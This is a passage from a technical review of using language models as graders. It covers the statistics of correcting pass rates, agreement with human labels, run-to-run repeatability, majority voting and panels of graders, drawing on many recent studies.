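$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the average number of criteria per reply and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same reply. Here $m$ is 6.64. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 664 verdicts would carry about as much information as 312 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 2.4 to 3.4 points. If a grader always got a reply's criteria all right or all wrong, there would be only 100 independent verdicts.

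Treating verdicts as independent can change a conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested whether showing a grader five marked examples helped it mark chemistry answers. Agreement rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, as 54 verdicts became right and 32 became wrong. This gain is statistically significant under a standard test that treats the verdicts as independent (p ≈ 0.02). But the verdicts came from only about 120 student answers, so Rao and Callison-Burch report the gain without claiming that it is significant.

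Resampling whole replies solves the problem. An evaluator draws replies at random with replacement until the new sample has as many replies as the original, keeps all the verdicts for each one, and recalculates the measure. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several replies share a source, the evaluator should resample the sources instead. Han and Kim did this because their 400 news summaries covered only 25 articles.

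### Correcting an observed pass rate

Developers usually want to know how often a model satisfies a rule, and the grader's pass rate is a biased answer. If the true share is $\theta$, the grader passes most of the compliant replies and some of the others, so the expected pass rate is

$$p = \theta\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests.

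$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}} = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

If the grader from the dose example passes 60% of a new model's replies, the corrected estimate of the true pass rate is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.70 = 50%. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 83% and too low when it is above, so it overestimates weak models more than good ones.

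Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought this correction to LLM graders and derived an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. When the number of graded replies is very large, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_1}\right]$$

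where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled rule-breaking and compliant replies. With 40 and 160, the corrected 50% has a margin of about 10 points either way, however many replies the grader reads. If people simply labelled 200 of the new model's replies and ignored the grader, the margin would be 7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. For all seven graders they tested, human labels alone would have given a less variable estimate than the corrected verdicts. The correction is more attractive when the grader is very accurate, or when one labelled set can serve for many later evaluations.

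Such reuse assumes that the error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It applied error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs and resampled both the papers and the error rates to get its intervals.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the assumption can fail. Two models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points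 because dividing by a J near zero magnifies small errors.

The correction also needs error rates measured in the same units as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, measured the share of defect types its grader caught, but the formula required the share of faulty conversation turns it caught, so the corrected figures were only rough. No correction can recover defects from a count of zero, as in one batch where the grader flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

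In an alternative called prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the new replies. The amount by which the grader's pass rate on that sample exceeds theirs is then subtracted from its pass rate on the full set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But the labelled replies must come from the same source as the rest. For example, the grader passed 81% of the original 200 replies, while 80% were labelled as passes. Subtracting that one-point difference from the new model's 60% would give 59%, but the true share is 50% if the error rates hold.

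In Fiedler's biology test, a tuned version of this method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval still did not contain the true gap. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model being compared, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs much between models.

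## How closely do current graders match human labels on written criteria?

When a criterion has one explicit requirement and the evidence is in the text, the best graders of 2026 match settled human labels about as well as individual people do. Agreement is much lower on quality scales and on questions where experts disagree, and some graders miss most violations.

### Explicit pass-or-fail criteria

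*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 outputs, each graded against a single criterion. In 1,615 cases the output was an AI agent's research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and in the other 843 it was the full record of a coding agent's work, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers resolved the disagreements by rechecking the texts.

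One criterion requires the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. In a condensed example, a user asks for a secret key and the assistant refuses, but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The grader passes the reply because refusing was right. The correct verdict is "fail" because the assistant revealed one of its hidden instructions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on the research reports, at 94.7% (a J of about 0.89), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on the coding records, at 89.4% (a J of about 0.79). The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, but this comparison favours them because most of the final labels are their own. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 51.6% on the reports, where random guessing scores 50%.

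Graders commonly passed outputs that met only part of a criterion and failed outputs for lacking something the criterion never required. Under the dose rule, a grader making these errors would pass "Take no more than 40 in a day", or fail "Take no more than 40 mg in a day" because it doesn't name the medicine.

Different graders mostly erred on different items. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. If wrong labels or unclear criteria had caused most of the errors, the graders would have erred on the same items. Strictness also varied with the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and lenient on reports, while the reverse was true of Claude Opus 4.7.

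These results apply to well-written criteria. Before the test, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of the removed criteria required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date or source to check against.

Smaller studies found similar agreement. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, agreed with labels from two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 criteria (kappa 0.76). The criteria were specific, such as whether a solution multiplies two given equations to obtain a product of 12. The policy produced the solutions at ten points during its training, so the test covered the kind of text that the grader rewarded. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether each of 90 replies contained a particular violation. The model matched six annotators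 in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), about as well as they matched one another.

### Criteria that experts read differently

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, grades replies against written criteria and includes a set of physicians' verdicts for checking the grader. The original grader was GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 of these verdicts, with two to five physicians judging each item. It used macro F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so random guessing scores at most about 0.5. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

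Gemma therefore matched a typical physician slightly better than another physician did, but both figures are low. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found the reverse on a much smaller subset of 52 English cases, where its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. On the Japanese cases, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51), and their overall scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. A grader can match physicians as well as they match each other and still score a reply very differently than a particular physician would.

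Graders can also be far stricter than experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three graders and three experts per item assessed 100 samples of AI-written research plans. The graders agreed with 89–98% of the experts' fail verdicts on rubric items, but with only 22–49% of their pass verdicts. The false-negative rate was therefore between 51% and 78%, and J was at most 0.47. The researchers think the graders and experts differed over plans that partly met a criterion. Training a policy on these verdicts would rarely reward a bad plan, but it would also fail to reward many good ones.

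*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-5.4, which was too generous when grading the correctness of a university chatbot's answers about postponing exams. GPT-5.4 and three people scored answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning support in the policy documents. GPT-5.4's correctness scores averaged 1.44, while the people's averaged 1.24. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and the people was measured with weighted kappa, which treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a two-point one. It was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness, compared with averages of 0.87 and 0.60 between pairs of human raters.

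The university chatbot ran a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B. When Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with an uncompressed version on another service, people rated the answers higher for correctness, and GPT-5.4's kappa on correctness rose to 0.46. Its kappa on groundedness barely changed, at 0.39. The two setups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, and the sample was only 43 questions. But GPT-5.4 was less reliable on the worse set of answers and understated how much worse they were, which would have misled a developer deciding whether the compressed version was good enough.

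### Rare violations

A committee of very recent models can still miss most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with human labels on 30 runs of AI agents. The committee matched the labels on 24 runs, or 80%, but it found only one of the five runs that people had labeled as violations. The other two of its six errors must have been false alarms. A grader that passed every run would have matched the labels on 25 runs, or 83%.

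The kappa of 0.14 and J of 0.12 show the problem. But five violations are too few to estimate a miss rate, because the 95% interval for the share the committee would catch runs from about 4% to 62%. The human labels were also less certain than usual, since the two annotators initially agreed on 27 of the 30 runs, with a kappa of 0.52.

### Which of these figures can be compared?

| Study | Grader | Items | Labellers | Grader and people | People with one another |
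|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,615 | Two groups, disagreements settled | 94.7% balanced accuracy | 94.5%, against settled labels |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 843 | Two groups, disagreements settled | 89.4% balanced accuracy | 90.5%, against settled labels |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | GPT-OSS-20B | 664 | Two of the researchers | 89.3%, kappa 0.76 | – |
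| *EUDAIMONIA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | Six annotators | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | Kappa within 0.05 of the grader's |
| *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | 29,511 | Two to five physicians per item | Macro F1 0.698 | Macro F1 0.672 |
| Farinas and colleagues, groundedness | GPT-5.4 | 39 | Three raters | Weighted kappa 0.40 | Weighted kappa 0.87 |
| Farinas and colleagues, correctness | GPT-5.4 | 43 | Three raters | Weighted kappa 0.14 | Weighted kappa 0.60 |
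| *Holding Agents Accountable* | Committee of three | 30 | Two annotators | 80%, kappa 0.14 | 90%, kappa 0.52 |

The safest comparison is between the last two columns of a single row, because the texts and the metric are the same. On that comparison, graders come close to people in the studies with explicit criteria and on HealthBench, and fall well short in the last three rows. Comparing down a column is much less informative, because the metrics, the shares of texts that pass, and the kinds of labels differ. For example, a perfect grader could score 100% against the settled labels used by Peng and colleagues, but no grader can always agree with several physicians who contradict one another.

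Human annotators can also misapply a rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that models follow a long, detailed content policy more faithfully than annotators do. According to the paper, annotators relied on intuition instead of the written text and often chose one category when several applied. Some of a grader's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors, especially if nobody has checked the disagreements against the rule.

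### Repeatable but wrong

The 21-grader study by Norman and colleagues found that a highly repeatable grader can be among the least accurate. The researchers collected about 541,000 verdicts on pairs of replies at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the 16 graders they tested for it, at 0.992. But on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled by which reply is objectively correct, it chose the right reply only 64.5% of the time. Its kappa of 0.289 was the third lowest of the 21 graders. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.875.

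Rankings also differed between sets of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. The models chose between two replies with their reasoning switched off, so the kappas don't estimate accuracy on written pass-or-fail criteria.

### Agreement between different graders

Two graders can agree on a pass-or-fail verdict while giving different scores. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B score the same 140 replies from 1 to 5 on harm and on strength of refusal. Some of the replies responded to requests for help with harmful acts. Bugaud counted a reply as complying with the request if its harm score was 3 or more. The graders agreed on whether a reply complied 94.9% of the time (kappa 0.90), but their exact scores matched for only 63.0% of replies on harm and 41.3% on strength of refusal.

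Most mismatches on harm were by one point, which matters only for replies near the cut-off, but there can be many of these. In the main experiment, 85.7% of replies to requests for surveillance designs scored at least 3 and 56.7% scored at least 4, so 29% scored exactly 3. A second grader that was one point more lenient about harm would have reversed the verdict on all of that 29%.

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) took rules from documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and financial regulations. Claude Opus 4.5 graded several models' replies against these rules. Gemini 3.7 Flash then regraded 1,732 of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 regraded 940. Agreement between graders was 84% on replies from Claude models and 64% on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute this gap to weaker models writing more borderline replies.

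The choice of grader had a large effect on the reported violation rates. GPT-4o's rate of breaking the Model Spec's hard constraints was 35.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader, and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two graders. The ranking of models barely changed, with only two nearly tied models swapping places. This suggests that rankings depend less on the grader than absolute rates do. The researchers did not compare these verdicts with human ones, so the ranking could still be wrong.

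The same caution applies to OpenAI's own Model Spec evaluation, which reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A different grader would probably change the 17-point difference less than it would change either figure. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests 16 models against developers' published specifications, averages the verdicts of three graders. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual grader but doesn't remove any bias that all three share.

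Some disagreements come from the specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, wrote requests that force a model to trade one value against another. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole Model Spec and judged whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI models complied with it. Pairs of graders agreed on 68–77% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

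In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. In another case, the model explained a simplified method for assessing loans. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the reply, but o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Neither grader was consistently stricter. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Model Spec, not from oversights.

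The measured failure rate depends heavily on how the graders' verdicts are combined. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a flag from any one grader was enough. The researchers chose difficult requests, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

### Graders that never use one of the labels

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight graders labeled replies to harmful requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On one set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, but it still agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them because most were clear refusals. Of the 128 replies Gemini labeled as compliance, Llama labeled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal.

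The two graders agree on 772 of 900 replies (86%) when the only question is whether the reply complied, but Llama's J against Gemini's verdicts is zero. A developer using Llama as the grader would conclude that the model never gave harmful help. On another set, the measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader.

The rubric probably contributed to these errors. It described evasion partly by surface features such as fiction, role-play and disclaimers, and many of the attacks hid harmful instructions inside stories. The small graders labelled replies by their style even though the prompt told them to judge the substance. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which is free, requires no human labels, and would immediately show if a grader never used one of the labels.

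A small human check suggests that the reference grader, Gemini, also missed compliant replies. Annotators labeled about 27–28% of replies as compliant in each of two sets, while Gemini labeled 15–17% of the same replies as compliant. The comparison is approximate because the annotators had two extra categories.

### Results by type of rule

Peng and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison between types of criteria. The averages below cover 17 graders and exclude Llama-3.1-8B.

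| Criterion concerns | Average balanced accuracy | Lowest and highest grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 93.8% | 91.7–95.6% |
| Reports: dates and numbers | 90.4% | 85.0–93.8% |
| Reports: facts | 88.8% | 82.3–93.8% |
| Reports: reasoning | 87.8% | 82.1–95.7% |
| Coding: requested outcome | 81.5% | 71.5–87.1% |
| Coding: planning and progress | 81.0% | 74.0–92.6% |
| Coding: system and project rules | 78.6% | 66.8–89.0% |
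| Coding: use of tools | 77.1% | 59.2–90.3% |

Almost every grader can check format, but weaker graders do much worse when they have to follow an argument or track what an agent did. This drop is smaller for the best graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 95.7% on reasoning and 95.6% on format. The coding records were about seven times as long as the reports, so length may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

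Graders agree with people less often on fine distinctions, even when their broad verdicts are reliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B classify what a model did with a claim after a user disputed it. When two people agreed on the answer, the grader matched them 44.9% of the time with four categories, and 85.2% after the researchers merged these into "kept" and "dropped". People find fine distinctions difficult too. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students gave identical scores on a five-point scale for only 56 of 100 replies. GPT-4.1 matched one of them 80% of the time and the other 62%.

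Graders also agree less with people when a rule is comparative or vague. When comparing two research plans, graders matched the experts' majority choice 78–84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which had clearer execution. In the legal study described earlier, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Claude Opus 4.7 matched people 97% of the time on whether a step of reasoning was present, but its conciseness scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with theirs. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because nearly every answer contained the steps, which makes 97% easy to reach, and the human scores varied little, which lowers the correlation.

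There is less evidence about rules that need outside knowledge. Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that depended on missing information, and the chatbot study gave mixed results on correctness. Many published rules also can't be graded from one reply. A panel of three models judged that only 489 of the 1,003 obligations collected by Rhodes and Singer could be kept or broken in a single response or action.

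Based on these studies, the best current graders will probably apply a rule well if it names one observable feature and the text contains everything needed to check it. An example is "The reply must state the maximum daily dose in milligrams." The rule "The reply must give sound advice about dosage" doesn't qualify, because the grader must decide what counts as sound and needs medical knowledge that the reply may not contain.

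## How is repeatability measured, and does repeated grading help?

An evaluator can measure repeatability without labels by running the grader several times on identical input and counting how often the verdict changes. Taking the majority verdict of several runs makes verdicts more stable, but it improves accuracy only on texts that the grader usually gets right.

### Flip rate, agreement between runs and unanimity

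Suppose a grader passes the two-tablet reply in 70% of runs. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the reply's most common verdict, which here is 30%. If a grader passes a reply $n_P$ times and fails it $n_F$ times in $N$ runs, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 1-\frac{\max(n_P,\,n_F)}{N}$$

Two runs agree if both pass the reply or both fail it. If $p$ is the probability of a pass, the chance of this is

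$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.49+0.09 = 58\%$$

Many papers instead report the share of items that get the same verdict in every run, as Tiwari did with three runs per reply. The chance that all $k$ runs agree on one reply is $p^k+(1-p)^k$.

| Pass probability | Flip rate | Two runs agree | Five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 59% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 95% |

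The number of runs affects these measures differently. Unanimity becomes rarer as runs are added, so a figure such as "95% unanimous" is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of runs. The flip rate tends to be too low when there are few runs. For the two-tablet reply, the true rate is 30%, but the measured rate would average 21% over three runs and 25% over five. Agreement between two runs, averaged over all possible pairs, isn't biased by the number of runs, so it is the safest measure for comparing studies.

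Graders that return a score need a different measure, because a change from 8 to 9 matters less than a change from 2 to 9. The usual choice is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. The rest comes from the grader scoring the same reply differently in different runs. The intraclass correlation is 1 if each reply gets the same score every time, and near 0 if the variation between runs is much larger than the differences between replies.

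### Why an average hides the unstable items

Two graders that each assess 100 replies can have the same mean flip rate of 4% but different patterns of flips. One might have a flip rate of 4% on every reply, while the other never changes its verdict on 90 replies and has a flip rate of 40% on the remaining ten. The second grader is much easier to work with, since a person could read the ten unstable replies and trust the grader to repeat itself on the rest. The mean doesn't distinguish between the two, so evaluators should also report how flips are distributed across items.

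Real graders tend to resemble the second one. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. The result was the same in all four runs for 94.7% of the exams. The other 23 exams averaged 19.88 out of 40, and the pass mark was 20. Small changes in the total are harmless for most students but decide the result for those near the pass mark.

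### Fifty runs on closely matched answers

The most detailed repeatability test is *The Coin Flip Judge?*, in which Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. The tasks included coding, mathematics and role-play. The answers were closely matched, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the same graders rated them separately.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each grader had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 pairs (28%). The highest flip rate was 56%, meaning the most common verdict came up in only 22 of the 50 runs. A rate above 50% was possible because the graders could also declare a tie.

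Yagubyan interprets the mean flip rate of 13.6% as roughly one verdict in seven changing on a rerun. This is probably too low, because two runs can disagree when either one departs from the majority verdict. Leaving ties aside, the mean implies two runs disagree between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how the flips are distributed.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs it takes to recover the most common verdict of the full 50. One run matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, three runs were enough for a 90% chance of matching it, and 11 were enough for 95%. Pairs again differed widely. For the 14 most stable pairs, three runs gave a 95% chance, but the other 15 pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the verdicts on an item approach an even split. If a grader gives one of two verdicts 70% of the time, 15 runs will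 recover that verdict with 95% probability, but at 55% it takes about 270 runs.

The same experiment shows that the intraclass correlation can be low even when a grader gives similar scores each time. For scores from 1 to 10, the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the scores for one answer typically varied by only about 0.6 points between runs. The correlation was low partly because nearly all the answers were good, which left few real differences to detect. If the quality of the answers had varied by about 2 points, the same noise would have given a correlation of about 0.92.

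These results don't transfer directly to a grader that checks a written rule. Choosing between two nearly equal answers is deliberately hard, whereas many replies clearly satisfy or break a rule. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position. Both graders are small, older models from one provider and ran at temperature 1, which allows more variation than a lower setting. With only 29 pairs, the 95% interval for each grader's mean flip rate runs from about 8% to 20%.

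### Binary labels, scales and explicit criteria

Repeatability depends heavily on what the grader has to decide. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight graders three times each on several tasks, including a pass-or-fail judgment of whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. On that task, Krippendorff's alpha between a grader's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. If the verdicts were evenly split between the two labels, these values would mean two runs agreed on roughly 66%, 81% and 89% of summaries.

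When the graders rated summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three graders were unreliable on fluency. The graders were also less repeatable when choosing the better of two conversations. Qwen3 32B was the most repeatable on that task, with an alpha of 0.56, but it made the same choice in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

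When each criterion states one explicit requirement, newer graders repeat their verdicts far more often than the graders in older studies did. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about software five times. Of 510 criterion checks, 99.2% had the same verdict in all five runs, and only about four varied. The clear criteria and the more capable grader probably both contribute, but the comparison with older studies doesn't show how much each does.

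*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used GPT-5 as the grader throughout and varied which model wrote the criteria. GPT-5 checked each criterion five times against a proposed code change. Its verdict varied for 2 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for 9 of 100 written by Qwen3 32B, a weaker model. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some instability comes from how the criteria are written. An evaluator who finds an unstable verdict should therefore reread the criterion before attributing the instability to the grader.

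### Stable criteria can still produce unstable grades

A reply's overall grade can be much less repeatable than the verdicts it is based on. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked AI agents to write follow-up papers to existing research and checked the results against detailed criteria approved by scientists. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

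| Identical in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the research task | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Criteria for integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade of a submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more repeatable than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria but much less repeatable on overall grades. A submission passed each part of the assessment only if it met every criterion in that part, so a single changed verdict could change the grade. If a submission has 20 criteria, and each has an independent 95% chance of a unanimous verdict, all 20 will be unanimous only 36% of the time. But a changed verdict doesn't affect the grade if the submission fails another criterion in the same part. Lee and colleagues think this happened more often with GPT-6 Astra.

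GPT-6 Astra also gave the same answer in all four runs on whether each submission passed both the integrity and completeness checks. But the answer was always no, so we can infer little about how consistent the grader would be on better papers.

Repeatability can differ between a score that adds up points and a pass that requires every criterion. In the geometry exams, which added up points, one changed criterion usually moved the total slightly without affecting the result. Developers should therefore measure repeatability for the output they will use, whether a single verdict, a weighted reward or an overall pass.

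### What a majority vote recovers

To take a majority vote, the evaluator runs the grader an odd number of times and keeps the more common verdict. If each of five runs passes the two-tablet reply with probability 0.7, the chance that at least three pass it is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.7)^j(0.3)^{5-j} = 0.309+0.360+0.168 \approx 84\%$$

The labellers decided that this reply breaks the dose rule, so voting raises the error rate on it from 70% to 84%, and 15 runs would raise it to 95%. If the correct verdict were "pass", voting would reduce the error rate from 30% to 16%. A majority vote tends to return the grader's most frequent verdict, so when that verdict is wrong, adding runs makes an error more likely.

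The effect on a whole test set depends on how the errors are distributed. For example, three graders could all have a false-positive rate of 25% when they run once on each reply.

| Behaviour on rule-breaking replies | False-positive rate, one run | False-positive rate, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes in 25% of runs | 25% | 10% |
| A quarter of the replies always pass and the rest never do | 25% | 25% |
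| 36% of the replies pass in 70% of runs and the rest never do | 25% | 30% |

Grading the labelled set several times distinguishes these graders, which a single run can't do, and shows whether voting is worth paying for.

The gains from repeated grading are usually small. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy on the factual-consistency task from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3 32B. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend voting because of these gains, but it takes three times as many calls, and even Qwen3 32B still made many errors.

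### Why repeated runs make the same mistakes

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much a grader's errors overlap across repeated calls. They sampled each grader several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies designed to mislead graders. Errors on two calls correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 graders and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax graders. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

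Separately sampled calls make correlated errors because they judge the same item. On some pairs almost every call is right, and on others almost every call is wrong. Yang and colleagues modelled this by letting the probability of a correct verdict vary from item to item. Their model predicted the accuracy of a vote on LLMBar to within 0.8 percentage points in the median case, while a model that treated the calls as independent was off by 7.8 points.

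The formula for the effective number of verdicts from one reply also applies to repeated calls, with calls in place of criteria. Five calls whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent calls, and five with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 1.3. This experiment also used comparisons, and some of the graders were very small, so the exact correlations may not apply to a strong grader checking explicit criteria. But if a grader's repeated verdicts are unanimous on 99% of its checks, voting has almost no random errors to remove.

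### Does a panel of different graders help?

Using different models makes the errors somewhat less alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the same formula the nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel was 72.0% accurate, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was less accurate than the best model, at 77.7% against 84.2%.

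Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and defined the correct answer as the majority choice of 100 annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Panels look more promising when the criteria are explicit. The three leading graders that Peng and colleagues compared mostly erred on different items, so a panel of them could correct many individual mistakes.

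Even then, the errors that remain may be the hardest to notice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheaper, specialized model was confident but wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three strong LLM graders was the same wrong answer. This isn't an overall error rate, because the cases were selected for the specialized model's mistakes, but it shows that a second kind of model can't be relied on to expose the first one's errors.

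Panels have a clearer advantage when graders differ in strictness. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models score one another's replies on MT-Bench and a mental-health benchmark. It separated each grader's fixed offset (how far its average score lies above or below the panel's) from other sources of variation. With one grader and one reply per question, the offset accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score on MT-Bench.

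For individual MT-Bench scores, the leftover variation was larger than the variation from grader offsets. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the leftover variance by a factor of 80, but a lenient grader is lenient on all 80 questions, so its offset remains. Besides run-to-run noise, the leftover variation includes cases where a grader is unusually strict on one question. Repeated runs wouldn't remove that strictness or the offset.

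Scoring more replies with a single grader has limited benefit. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a single randomly chosen grader disagreed with the full panel about the best model in roughly half of all trials, whether it scored 5 or 50 replies per question. Rotating the five graders across replies reduced the disagreement to 20% at 5 replies per question and 0.2% at 50, with the same number of calls. The reference was the panel's average, not human labels.

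Repeated runs are also a poor way to estimate a model's overall pass rate. Suppose the grader passes 80% of replies, and 10% of the replies are borderline and pass in 60% of runs. Grading each reply five times instead of once reduces the variance of the estimated pass rate by only about 12%. Using the same number of calls to grade five times as many replies once each reduces it by 80%.

### Sending unstable verdicts to people

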